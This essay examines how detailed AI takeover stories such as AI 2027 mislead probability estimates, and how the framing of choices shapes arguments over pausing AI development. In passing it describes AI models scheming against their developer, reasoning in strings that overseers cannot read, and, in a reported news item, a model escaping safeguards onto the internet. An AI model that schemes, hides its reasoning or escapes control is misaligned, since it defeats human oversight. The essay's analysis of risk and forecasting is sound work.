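# Detailed AI takeover stories, the conjunction problem, and the framing of a pause

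## The two problems: detailed stories and framed choices

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence systems gain power that humans cannot take back. A person can claim only that AI will take power from humans this century, or can offer a takeover scenario, a step-by-step account of how that could happen. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month scenario in which a fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds AI systems to speed up its own AI research. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal the weights of its model Agent-2 (weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, and anyone with a copy can run it). By September 2027 a later model, Agent-4, has different goals from the ones the company tried to train into it, and it is willing to scheme against the company to pursue its own. One of the story's two endings is a takeover.

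A reader can easily finish that story with a higher credence in takeover (the probability they give it) than the bare claim would have produced. But the story is less probable than the bare claim, because it ends in takeover and so can only come true if the bare claim does too. The bare claim also comes true in many futures where the details differ, such as those where the company is Chinese, the theft fails, or the year is 2041.

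Besides that mismatch, a second problem arises when people go from asking how likely takeover is to asking whether AI developers should pause their work because of it. A framing is a description of a choice that makes some outcomes, comparisons or options prominent and leaves others out. It can lead people to decide for or against a pause before they have compared the options.

### Why a longer story is a less likely one

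Each claim that must be true for a story to be true is a conjunct of that story. By the conjunction rule, "A and B" can never be more probable than A alone. The chain rule gives the reason, and also the size of the drop:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

The last term is the probability of B given that A has happened. It cannot exceed 1, so the product cannot exceed P(A). Suppose, purely for illustration, that there is a 30% chance that a leading model's weights are stolen, and an 80% chance that an arms race follows if they are. The chance of both is then 24%. Adding a third event multiplies that figure by the event's probability given the first two, and so on for each later event in the story.

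Ten steps, each 90% likely given those before it, come to 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 35%. Somebody who finds every single step convincing should still bet against the whole. The result depends heavily on the number of steps and on how sure each one is:

| Probability of each step, given those before | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
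| 80% | 33% | 11% | 1% |

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is right only when each is conditional on the earlier steps having happened, or when the steps are independent. If a person rates each of ten steps at 90% without assuming that the earlier ones happened, the probability of all ten could lie anywhere from 0 to 90%. It is 90% if the steps always succeed or fail together, and zero if the failures never overlap, so that exactly one step fails in every possible future.

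A story's vividness (how concrete and easy to picture it is) and narrative coherence (how well its parts fit and explain one another) can hide this arithmetic. The conjunction fallacy is the error of judging "A and B" more probable than A alone or B alone. The entry on it at the forum LessWrong notes that a fleshed-out story sounds more plausible than a description with only a few facts, and that people tend to turn this plausibility straight into a probability. The entry adds that each extra detail makes a claim less probable, which is true unless the detail is certain given the rest, and few details in a forecast are.

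Coherence can make a story more probable. If the theft of the weights really would push two governments into a race, then the race is likely given the theft, and a story that links them is more probable than one that combines two unrelated events of the same kind. But the whole story still cannot be more probable than its least likely part. Vivid details do not make a story more probable. Naming the month, or the number of servers the thieves used, makes the scene easier to imagine but adds another way for the story to be wrong.

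### Why takeover can be likelier than any story of it

An outcome is disjunctive if it can come about by any of several routes. If the routes do not overlap, its probability is the sum of their probabilities. For example, a hundred mutually exclusive stories, each with a probability of 0.2%, give their shared ending a probability of 20%. A critic could still correctly say that any one of these stories will almost certainly not happen.

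The theft of weights shows the same thing on a smaller scale. Keep its probability at 30%, and suppose that takeover follows in 20% of the futures with a theft and in 10% of the futures without one:

P(takeover) = (0.3 × 0.2) + (0.7 × 0.1) = 0.06 + 0.07 = 13%

The story "theft, then takeover" has a probability of 6%. Takeover, with or without a theft, has a probability of 13%, and most of that comes from futures in which nobody steals anything. Proof that the theft could never succeed would lower the credence in takeover only to 10%.

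*AI 2027*, which calls itself "one of many possible futures", contains both replaceable and irreplaceable details. At one point in the scenario, AI systems stop reasoning in readable text and start passing long strings of numbers to themselves, which their overseers cannot follow. *AI 2027* says that if this technique never arrives, something "functionally similar" may have the same effect, such as an artificial language that humans cannot easily interpret. But it also says that the systems might keep reasoning in mostly faithful English, and that this would make the story considerably more hopeful. A reader who expects AI reasoning to stay legible therefore has a reason to lower their estimate of the chance of takeover, but doubts about the particular technique say little about that chance.

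None of this shows that takeover is likely. Continued human control is also disjunctive, since AI systems might never become capable enough, their developers might train them well, or governments might step in early. Routes to takeover that look separate may also share a requirement. If every route needs AI systems that are both able and inclined to overpower human opposition, then takeover cannot be more probable than the existence of such systems, however many routes there are. How many routes are open and how much they share are facts about the world that can't be derived from the rules of probability.

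### What a pause is, and why it is in dispute now

A pause is a halt or slowdown in the development of the most capable AI systems, usually called frontier systems. It is unilateral if one company or country pauses alone, and coordinated if rivals pause together under an agreement.

The word "pause" covers measures of very different size. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* describes two by single companies. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September 2026, after an internal model got past security safeguards and onto the internet. In November Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, delayed the first and largest stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that Anthropic's delay, with its other research continuing, pushes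 back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low. A bill by the American senator Bernie Sanders would go much further. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026), it would ban superintelligent AI, meaning systems that surpass human abilities, and stop work on other advanced systems until new safety rules are in place.

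Sanders plans to reintroduce the bill in January 2027, to a changed Congress. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the midterm elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers, and that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. The industry's position has also shifted. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that on 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for government to have the power to temporarily halt the development of advanced systems.

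### Credences and stakes in one table

Many people in the field hold credences in disaster that are far from zero. Smith (2026), in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. Smith also cites a large survey of AI researchers in which the median answer for extinction or something similarly bad was 5 to 10%, depending on the wording. (These figures concern extinction and comparable disasters, which overlap with takeover without being the same thing.)

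A number like that is not enough to decide what to do. The decision also depends on how good or bad the possible outcomes are, which can be expressed as numbers called utilities. The expected utility of an option is the average of its outcomes' utilities, each weighted by its probability if one takes that option. In this example, catastrophe has utility 0 and a future with advanced AI and no catastrophe has utility 100. Even without a catastrophe, a pause delays cures and economic growth, so the good outcome in that row has utility 100 − c, where c is the loss from the delay. The probabilities are again invented.

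| | Catastrophe | No catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| **Continue** | probability 10%, utility 0 | probability 90%, utility 100 |
| **Pause** | probability 5%, utility 0 | probability 95%, utility 100 − c |

Continuing has an expected utility of 90. Pausing has 0.95 × (100 − c), which is greater than 90 as long as c is below about 5.3. Two people can therefore accept every probability in the table and still disagree about pausing. If one thinks the delay would subtract 2 points, she gets 93.1 for the pause and supports it, while someone who thinks it would subtract 10 gets 85.5 and opposes it. More argument about how AI might seize power will not resolve their disagreement, which is about how much would be lost by delaying.

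Two people can also both favor a pause when one thinks the risk is twenty times as high as the other does. If the first thinks a pause would cut the risk from 40% to 20% but take 10 points off the value of a good outcome, pausing scores 72 and continuing scores 60. If the second thinks it would cut the risk from 2% to 1% but take off half a point, pausing scores about 98.5 and continuing scores 98.

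The table also shows that a high probability of catastrophe is not by itself a reason to pause. The case for a pause depends on how much it would reduce that probability. For someone who thinks catastrophe is 90% likely with or without a pause, pausing has drawbacks and no benefit.

Public arguments usually combine these inputs, and it helps to separate them. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) reports that in a Senate speech in early December 2026, Sanders granted that the experts' fears might be misplaced and said he would "rather be safe than sorry". His argument rests on the stakes, so it needs only a modest credence in disaster. It also assumes that a pause is safe and would do little harm, which some opponents deny. *DealBook AGI panel* (Constantin, 2026) reports a clash between Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher who wants frontier training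 paused, and the technology entrepreneur Max Hodak, who said that a ban on training would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state". Hodak could accept all of Hendrycks's probabilities and still make that objection, since it concerns the size of c.

The dispute between Amodei and Lifland is more complicated. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and gives three reasons in a single sentence. The first, that AI has great benefits, concerns what delay would sacrifice. The second, that he believes AI can be built safely, concerns probability. The third, that authoritarian states must not build it first, concerns a bad outcome missing from the two columns above. Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, wants AI research and development paused as soon as possible, and his reply is mostly about probabilities. He thinks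 getting the risk very low takes many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and therefore probably needs an international agreement. If negotiations failed and the Chinese leadership seemed set on racing regardless, he too would resume development, as slowly as possible without losing the race. They are closer on stakes than their conclusions suggest, but they disagree about how far careful work at home can reduce the risk and what a pause would achieve abroad.

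Amodei also objects to the picture of AI development as a roll of dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because that chance depends on how developers build the systems. In effect, he is asking for another row in the table, for slower development under stricter safeguards. This is a fair objection to any two-row table, including the one above, and it shows how much the choice of options can affect the conclusion. Comparing AI development with Russian roulette draws attention to the catastrophe column and to the folly of pulling the trigger at all. Talk of a race with China draws attention to what a rival does while one side pauses. People who use either framing make assumptions about both probabilities and stakes, and seldom distinguish between them.

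Several kinds of evidence bear on the two problems. Probability theory can be used to calculate how much a new story should change a credence, and controlled experiments measure how much detail sways people in practice. Structured expert estimates give probabilities for the steps to takeover, and published scenarios let us compare some of those steps with what happened. For the choice to pause, decision analysis identifies the assumptions behind each framing, and surveys show how people's answers change with the stories they read and the wording of the question.

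## What a detailed story should do to a probability

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, argues in *Burdensome Details* that every detail in a forecast is a burden, and that whoever adds one should be able to say how they know it. He imagines a futurist describing how China refuses to abide by an international control agreement, an arms race follows, and humanity slides into a war fought with nanotechnology (machines on the scale of molecules). Yudkowsky asks where the detail about China came from. A reader of *AI 2027* can ask the same about its Chinese spies.

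Evidence for one part of a story doesn't justify believing the rest. Yudkowsky recalls talking to someone who was taken with a theory that universes replicate through black holes, and that they evolved to make advanced civilizations manufacture those black holes. The theorist had offered support for the claim that universes replicate, and the listener had accepted the whole theory. In the same way, evidence that spies can steal a model's weights supports the theft in a takeover story, but does little to show whether humans would lose control afterwards.

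Yudkowsky also suggests measuring the "absurdity" of a claim in bits. Each bit halves the probability, so one bit is 1 in 2 and four bits are 1 in 16. In his example, the prediction that President Ronald Reagan would cut federal support to local governments gets one bit, and the prediction that he would provide support for unwed mothers gets four. Together they add up to five bits, or about 3%. Yudkowsky thinks people average the bits instead of adding them. The average, 2.5 bits, corresponds to a probability of about 18%, nearly three times the 6% for the support for unwed mothers alone.

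As with multiplying probabilities, adding the bits is only right if the second detail's bits are calculated assuming the first is true. Reagan might have agreed to support unwed mothers as part of a bargain that got him his cuts, and then the pair would come to less than five bits, though never less than four. A commenter on *Burdensome Details* suggests that people go wrong here by instead estimating how likely one event is if the other happens. Evidence for a detail reduces the number of bits it adds.

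### Three probabilities for one story

Another commenter on the essay replies that futurists who give details usually mean only that something like their story will happen, and that many people can't follow an abstract warning without an example. *Frankenstein* had practically no chance of coming true as written, but it conveys the danger of reckless experiments to people who would ignore a general statement. The commenter concedes that some readers will mistake the fictional details for the actual claim.

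We can better judge how much this reply achieves by separating three probabilities: that the exact story comes true, that its outcome comes about by that kind of route, and that the outcome comes about by any route. The figures invented earlier were 6% for takeover after a theft of weights and 13% for takeover by any route. Suppose also that the thieves are Chinese in half of the futures where the theft leads to takeover, and that one in fifty of those thefts happens in February 2027.

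| | Theft of weights, then takeover | ... and the thieves are Chinese | ... and they strike in February 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact story | 6% | 3% | 0.06% |
| Takeover after a theft of weights | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Takeover by any route | 13% | 13% | 13% |

Added detail lowers only the top row, which futurists, on the commenter's account, rarely ask anyone to believe.

The commenter's reply still leaves the author with claims to justify, because the route is itself a conjunction: the theft must succeed, somebody must build systems that seek power and can get it, and people must fail to stop them. An illustration makes such a claim easier to understand but gives no reason to believe it, so Yudkowsky's question about how we know applies to each step.

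Authors may also be tempted to broaden their claim after a detail of the story fails. If no theft takes place, an author can say that the story was really about governments racing each other, whatever the cause. The broader claim is more probable but harder to test, and an author can keep broadening it indefinitely. Readers can hold authors to their claims only if the authors say beforehand which steps the argument depends on.

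### Routes the reader had overlooked

Under the conjunction rule, a detailed claim can't be more probable than a shorter claim it contains, given the same evidence. But hearing the detailed claim can still make a person more confident of the shorter one, because the details may give her something to check. Someone asked whether 8,051 can be divided by any whole number other than 1 and itself might put the chance at 50%. If she is then told that 8,051 is 83 times 97, she can check the multiplication and become certain.

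A takeover story can do the same, though less conclusively. Suppose a reader puts the probability of takeover at 4%: 2% through stolen weights, 1% through a model escaping from the company that trained it, and 1% through anything else. She then reads a story in which companies and governments hand decisions over to AI systems, one after another, until they can't take them back. She had never considered this kind of route, and after thinking it over she gives it 2% by itself. It belongs under "anything else", so she has to raise that category to at least 2%, and her total to at least 5%.

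The total is exactly 5% only if she thinks she has now listed every route. If she keeps 0.9% for routes she still hasn't thought of, the total is 5.9%. She may want to keep more than 0.9%, since she has just learned that one overlooked route was more probable than she had thought all overlooked routes were combined.

Not every new story has this effect. If she had given the new route only half a percent, it would have fitted inside the 1% and the total could have stayed at 4%. If the story turns out to be the stolen-weights route with different characters, she has already counted it. She also needs reasons for the 2%, since people can raise a total merely because somebody has unpacked a general event into a list of specific ways it could happen.

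Yudkowsky also acknowledges that people can overlook ways an outcome could happen. He discusses forecasters who underrated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations, and says it might have helped them to think of possible reasons for a suspension. They were judging the chance of a suspension for any reason, but may have judged it as if there were no reason for one.

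A story can also weaken a reason for thinking takeover impossible. Suppose someone is 98% sure that software without a body could never overpower people, and would put takeover at 5% if that objection failed. His probability of takeover is then 2% of 5%, or 0.1%. Then he reads a story in which an AI system earns money online and pays people to do its physical work. If this leaves him only 50% sure of the objection, his probability should rise to 2.5%. This holds even if the rest of the plot is implausible, because that one scene is enough to show him what was wrong with his objection.

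Readers who update in this way should sometimes lower their probability. Suppose the woman at 4% is about to hear the best story a worried expert can offer, and she thinks there is an even chance it will raise her probability to 5%. If it doesn't, because it relies on a step she knows is impossible or only repeats what she had already counted, she should drop to 3%. Her current probability has to equal the average of the probabilities she might end up with, weighted by how likely each one is. Someone who raises their probability after good stories but never lowers it after bad ones will drift upward regardless of the truth.

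### The author's choice of story

A story's coherence is much weaker evidence than its contents, because the reader doesn't know how many other stories the author discarded. By Bayes' rule, new evidence multiplies the odds of a claim by the probability of that evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A coherent takeover story therefore supports takeover only to the extent that such a story would be harder to produce if takeover weren't coming.

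Suppose a randomly chosen takeover plot has a 2% chance of being coherent in a world headed for takeover and a 1% chance in a world that isn't. If someone draws one plot at random and it is coherent, the likelihood ratio is 2, and a 4% credence in takeover should rise to about 7.7%. But authors select their plots. One who tries 300 independent plots and publishes the best will find at least one coherent plot 99.8% of the time in the first world and 95% of the time in the second. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.05, and the reader's credence should rise from 4% to only about 4.2%, even if the plot is the same.

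An equally skilled author could have written a story that ends well. The theory that coherence justifies our beliefs faces a similar problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* calls the alternative systems objection. For any coherent system of beliefs, one can conceive of equally coherent systems that contradict it. If smooth storytelling in the takeover ending of *AI 2027* raises a reader's credence in takeover, smooth storytelling in the other ending should lower it again, leaving her roughly where she began.

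Selection does less damage when she can check what she is given. The factors of 8,051 are correct whoever picked them, and an overlooked route to takeover is real even if a campaigner pointed it out. However, campaigners supply only routes to takeover. She could fill in her "anything else" for takeover, story by story, and never examine the ways in which people might keep control, such as a cheap test that exposes scheming models or an early accident that frightens governments into acting. The remedy is to ask for an equally careful story with a good ending. If capable authors keep needing an implausible step to reach one, that is evidence for takeover that no number of stories with bad endings could provide.

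### Why agreement between witnesses is different

Detectives and juries rely on coherence, so it seems odd that it should count for so little. In *Solving the Riddle of Coherence* (2003), the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann explain when it deserves trust. They imagine a murder inquiry in which one source says that the killer wore a butler's jacket, a second that the weapon was a kitchen knife, and a third that the butler was having an affair with the victim's wife. The reports fit together, which makes the story more credible if the sources are independent and partially reliable, meaning that each is sometimes wrong but does better than a coin toss.

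Independence can fail in two ways. The sources may have met and agreed on a story. Or all three may have seen only the jacket, with the second and third guessing at the knife and the affair and reporting their guesses as facts. In both cases, the fit between the reports is almost no evidence that they are true.

Bovens and Hartmann (2004), in *Coherence*, a chapter of their book *Bayesian Epistemology*, give the probability of a claim after n independent witnesses have all asserted it:

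P(claim, after n reports) = a / (a + (1 − a) × xⁿ)

Here a is the probability before anyone spoke, and x is the chance that a witness asserts the claim when it is false, divided by the chance that they assert it when it is true. If a claim starts at 10% and witnesses are twice as likely to assert it when it is true as when it is false, x is 0.5. One witness then raises the probability to 18%, two to 31%, three to 47% and five to 78%. Each further witness multiplies the odds against the claim by x, because if the claim is false, all of them must have been mistaken separately.

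Stories consist of different details, though, not one claim repeated. Philosophers have had a dispute that closely resembles the one about *Burdensome Details*. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued in 1994 that coherence is no sign of truth, because one can often make a set of claims more coherent by adding an explanation, and every addition makes the whole set less probable. For example, "Tweety is a bird" and "Tweety cannot fly" fit together poorly. Adding "Tweety is a penguin" makes them coherent, but the three claims are jointly less probable than the original two. Bovens and Erik Olsson replied that this calculation ignores the fact that somebody reported each claim. With the reports included, a longer set can be more probable than a shorter one.

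Suppose 49% of the pets in a town are birds that can fly, 49% are other animals that can't, 1% are bats and 1% are flightless birds. Four in five of the flightless birds are penguins. Before any source describes a pet, the pet has a 1% chance of being a flightless bird and a 0.8% chance of being a penguin. Suppose also that each source is ten times as likely to make its claim if the claim is true as if it is false.

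| Probability that the whole account is true | "A bird" and "cannot fly" | "A bird", "cannot fly" and "a penguin" |
|---|---|---|
| A separate, independent witness for each detail | 9% | 44% |
| One speaker for the whole account | 9% | 7% |

With separate witnesses, the penguin report raises the account's probability from 9% to 44%. With only two reports, Tweety could easily have been an ordinary flying bird, since just one witness had to be wrong. After the third report, two witnesses would have to be wrong independently. The conjunction rule still holds, because given all three reports, "a flightless bird" has a probability of about 46%, slightly higher than "a penguin". When a single speaker tells the whole story, adding the penguin lowers the probability, because it only gives the speaker one more thing to be wrong about.

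Someone who writes a takeover scenario is in the bottom row, but in a worse position than the speaker there, who may have seen the pet, because nobody has seen the future. After deciding that spies steal a model, the writer works out that a race would follow, much as the witness who saw the jacket guessed at the knife. The race fits the theft because the writer derived it from the theft. The fit may reflect sound reasoning about how governments behave, in which case the reader should examine that reasoning.

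The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes proofs that no measure of coherence always favors the story more likely to be true, even if the witnesses are independent and individually credible. Bovens and Hartmann found pairs of stories in which neither is more coherent than the other, because which one gains more from its witnesses' reports depends on how reliable the witnesses are.

### Scenarios with several authors

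Several forecasters wrote *AI 2027*, but a reader can't count them as independent witnesses, because co-authors confer and settle on one text. A reader can't tell from that text whether all of them expect the theft or one proposed it and the others let it stand. In the example that started at 10%, five independent witnesses would raise the probability to 78%, while one would raise it to only 18%.

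Conferring can make a report more reliable than any of its authors would have been alone, because colleagues catch each other's mistakes. If each member alone would be twice as likely to assert a claim when it is true as when it is false, and discussion makes the team four times as likely, their joint report raises the claim's probability from 10% to 31%. Two members reporting independently would raise it by the same amount, and five would raise it much further.

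Forecasters who have never met aren't fully independent either. They read the same papers, look at the same charts of AI progress and often share assumptions about what the charts mean, so they resemble the witnesses who all saw the one jacket. This limits how much their agreement can show. If the shared evidence would have a one in five chance of leading all of them to assert a claim even if it were false, their agreement can raise the claim's probability from 10% to no more than about 36%, however many forecasters there are.

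Agreement among scenario writers would count for more if each wrote down probabilities for the main steps before any discussion, and still more if they started with different evidence and expectations. What they agree on also matters. If five people working separately wrote scenarios that shared only an ending, that would be some evidence for takeover by some route, but none for any particular plot. Even the shared ending would count only if the writers had been free to choose a different one.

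All of this assumes that each forecaster's report is evidence on its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out a proof that if independent reports each leave a claim's probability unchanged, then all of them together leave it unchanged, however well they agree. In the formula, x is then 1, and the claim stays at 10% no matter how many reports there are. The only way forecasters can show that their reports are informative is through their record on earlier predictions.

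## Experiments on why detail makes an event seem likelier

The best-known demonstration of the conjunction fallacy concerns a fictional woman called Linda. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) told 142 students that Linda was 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and that as a philosophy student she had worried about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They then asked whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second cannot be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% of the students chose it.

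The description of Linda causes the error. When Tversky and Kahneman left it out and called her only a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone ranked "feminist bank teller" as less likely than either "feminist" or "bank teller". Tversky and Kahneman think people judge probability by representativeness, or how well something fits a stereotype or other mental model. Linda sounds like a feminist and nothing like a bank teller, so adding feminism makes the statement fit her better while making it less likely to be true. In a version with eight statements about Linda, some people ranked them by probability and others by how closely she resembled the typical person each statement described. The two groups' average ranks had a correlation of 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match.

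Training and expertise did little to prevent the error. Doctoral students in decision science made it with the longer list 85% of the time. When practicing physicians ranked a patient's possible symptoms by likelihood, on average 91% of them put a rare symptom combined with a typical one above the rare symptom alone.

### Whether people misunderstood the question

In *The ‘Conjunction Fallacy’ Revisited* (1999), the psychologists Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer argue that many people who give the "wrong" answer are not reasoning badly. In everyday speech "probable" can mean plausible or believable, and listeners assume that anyone who describes Linda at such length wants them to use the description. A person who takes the question to be "which sounds more like Linda?" sensibly picks the longer statement. Readers may also assume that "Linda is a bank teller", printed next to the longer statement,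 means she is a bank teller and not a feminist.

Tversky and Kahneman had tested some of these readings. They changed the shorter statement so that Linda was a bank teller "whether or not" she was active in the feminist movement, and 57% of students still rated the combination more likely. They also asked which statement students would rather bet on for a $10 prize, and 56% picked the combination. Both figures are well below 85%, so misreading probably explains some of the original errors, though the new versions may also have helped people notice the logic.

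Another of their bets, which did not mention probability, used a die with four green faces and two red ones. Students chose a sequence of colors and would win $25 if it turned up somewhere in 20 rolls. One sequence was red, green, red, red, red. Another was the same with an extra green in front, so it could never win unless the shorter one won too. Among students who played for real money, 65% chose the longer sequence, which has a larger share of green, the die's more common color.

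Few of the students Tversky and Kahneman talked to had noticed that one sequence contained the other. When they gave a new group the argument for each choice, 76% accepted the correct argument. The same approach failed with the Linda problem, where 65% preferred the argument that Linda resembles a feminist more than a bank teller.

### Forecasters who saw only one version

People who read a takeover story rarely see the bare claim beside it. Tversky and Kahneman's forecasting studies come closer to this situation because each participant saw only one version of an event. In July 1982, they recruited 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of both a suspension and a Soviet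 invasion of Poland. In a similar study of 245 students, half estimated the chance of a disastrous flood, and the other half estimated the chance of such a flood caused by an earthquake. The table shows geometric means, which are less distorted by a few very high answers than ordinary averages are.

| Outcome (and added cause) | Outcome alone | Outcome with cause |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension of US-Soviet relations (Soviet invasion of Poland) | 0.14% | 0.47% |
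| 30% fall in American oil consumption (dramatic rise in oil prices) | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| Flood in North America that drowns over 1,000 people (earthquake in California) | 2.2% | 3.1% |

The inconsistency is larger than the gap between these figures. If the forecasters thought a Polish invasion accounted for half the chance of a suspension, then 0.47% for both events implies 0.94% for a suspension from any cause, nearly seven times the other group's estimate.

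Using separate groups removes one objection to the Linda problem, because somebody who sees only "suspension" has no reason to read it as "suspension without an invasion". The earthquake question also has no "and" to misread, since it asks about an earthquake causing a flood. Some forecasters may still have estimated how probable a suspension would be if the Soviet Union invaded, instead of how probable it was that both would happen.

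The results don't show which group was further from the truth. The invasion may have made a suspension seem too likely, or the people who saw only the suspension may have been unable to think of a reason for one, as Yudkowsky suggests, making their estimate of 0.14% too low. Neither event happened in 1983, but both estimates made that likely. A gap between readers of a takeover story and people who see only the bare claim would be just as hard to interpret, particularly because a story can give its readers good reasons to change their estimates.

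Tversky and Kahneman conclude that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but can badly mislead people who rely mainly on them to estimate probabilities. They point out that, besides inviting the conjunction fallacy, scenarios favor outcomes reached through a series of likely steps, such as the success of a careful plan. The plan may be just as likely to fail, but it can fail in many ways that are each unlikely, so no single story represents failure well. A reader who follows an AI system's plan to seize power, or a company's plan to keep its AI systems safe, may therefore underrate the ways it could go wrong.

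They also warn that they designed their problems to produce errors. Their percentages show that the error can be common, but we can't infer from them how often it occurs in ordinary forecasting.

### Why a plausible cause raises the estimate

To test whether a causal link makes a combination of events seem likelier, Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 students about Mr. F., a man chosen at random from a health survey. The students judged whether it was more probable that he had had a heart attack, or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. The combination was wrongly chosen by 58% of them. When another group was asked about Mr. F. having had a heart attack and an unrelated Mr. G. being over 55, only 29% made the same error. Mr. G. was as likely to be over 55 as Mr. F., but his age had no connection with Mr. F.'s heart.

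A motive can have the same effect as a cause. In another problem, the police are investigating Mr. P., a mild-mannered businessman with a conviction for smuggling. One group of students considered whether he had killed an employee, and 23% ranked this as more likely than his being a drug addict. A second group considered whether he had killed an employee to stop him talking to the police, and 50% ranked that above drug addiction. Tversky and Kahneman found that a motive tends to raise the estimate if it explains the act well, seems fairly likely in itself, and would not have occurred to people unprompted. The theft of a model's weights, offered as the cause of an arms race, could easily meet all three conditions for a reader new to the subject.

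Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people find it more natural to judge the probability of an effect given its cause than the probability of both. Suppose an invasion has a 1% chance of happening and would lead to a suspension 20% of the time. The probability of both is only 0.2%, but the 20% comes to mind more readily and acts as an anchor, pulling the final estimate toward it. People don't simply report the larger number, though. When Tversky and Kahneman asked what percentage of men over 55 had had heart attacks, the average answer was 59%. Students who made the conjunction error on a similar question said, on average, that 45% of all the men were over 55 and had had heart attacks.

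Yudkowsky suggests that people average the improbability of details when they should add it up, and some evidence fits this. Carlson and Yates (1989), in *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, found that people very often rate "A or B" as less likely than one of the two events, though it is always at least as likely as either. The error was not caused by people reading "or" as ruling out both events happening. Carlson and Yates think the pattern of errors is consistent with averaging. If they are right, people may also underestimate the chance that an AI takeover happens by at least one of several routes, because the less likely routes lower their estimate when they should raise it.

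But averaging can't be the whole explanation. In one of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, a student called Peter is training to run the mile, and his best time this season is 4:06. Almost half of the 96 students asked about his next race thought that he was more likely to run the second half in under 1:55 and finish in under four minutes than they thought either event was. An average of two probabilities always lies between them, so averaging wouldn't rank the combination above both. A fast second half would explain a fast mile, and people seem to judge a story more likely when its parts explain each other.

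### Counting cases

Tversky and Kahneman reduced the error sharply by changing how they asked the question. They first asked students to estimate the percentage of men in a health survey who had had a heart attack, and the percentage who were over 55 and had had one. 65% gave the second group a higher figure. When students had to estimate the percentage of men over 55 before answering, only 31% made the error. When the researchers instead asked how many of 100 men belonged to each group, 25% made it. With both changes, the rate was 11%.

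The researchers think that counting individuals leads people to picture one group inside another. A forecaster could try this by imagining 100 possible futures, counting those in which spies steal a leading model, and then counting how many of those end in takeover. But nobody can survey possible futures the way they can survey men with heart attacks, so it is unclear how much of the benefit forecasters would get.

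Hertwig and Gigerenzer took the success of frequency questions as a sign that people reason well when they understand what they have to estimate. Kahneman disagreed, and in 2001 he and Hertwig published *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, an "adversarial collaboration" that the two opponents designed together with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as arbiter. They asked people to estimate how many women like Linda were bank tellers and how many were feminist bank tellers, varying the phrase that joined the two attributes in case people took "and" to mean "or". Frequency questions did not reliably remove the conjunction effect, which depended on the phrasing and on the other items in the list. Hertwig and Kahneman still drew different conclusions from the results.

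### Surprise and learning

*Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy* (Maguire, Moser and colleagues, 2018) defends people's answers in a different way. It distinguishes pure chance, such as the roll of a fair die, from ordinary events, which can teach an observer something about how the world works. It argues that people judge how likely an ordinary event is by how little it would surprise them. Four heads in a row may make someone suspect a biased coin. Four heads and then two tails looks more like what a fair coin would produce, so it is less surprising, although it is less probable. The paper proves that adding events can reduce surprise in this way. The conjunction effect shrank in two of its experiments, one that reworded the standard problems to rule out learning and another that let people learn how the outcomes came about.

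Tversky and Kahneman had already considered and rejected surprise as an explanation. They thought it would be absurd to bet on the less surprising of two such outcomes, and they pointed out that surprise doesn't explain errors in estimates of how many people belong to a group. Surprise may well be part of why detail appeals to people, since an unexplained suspension of relations would be more puzzling than one that followed an invasion. But someone preparing for a suspension still needs to know how likely it is.

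The critics are probably right that many people who fail the Linda problem are answering a reasonable question that the researchers did not mean to ask. The forecasters' result is harder to dismiss, because they estimated numerical probabilities and never saw the shorter and longer versions together. Even a complete explanation of the error would not make it a good way to judge how likely an event is.

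### Imagining and explaining an outcome

Imagining an event can also make people think it more likely, even if no one tells them a story about it. Before the American presidential election of 1976, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. He reported in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978) that people thought a candidate more likely to win if they had imagined his victory.

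Carroll attributed this to availability, the tendency to judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman demonstrated the tendency by asking people how many seven-letter words ending in "ing" they would expect in four pages of a novel. The median answer was 13.4. Other people estimated the number of seven-letter words with "n" as the sixth letter, and their median was 4.7, even though every word in the first group is also in the second. Words ending in "ing" are easier to think of, just as a concrete takeover plot is easier to picture than "some other route".

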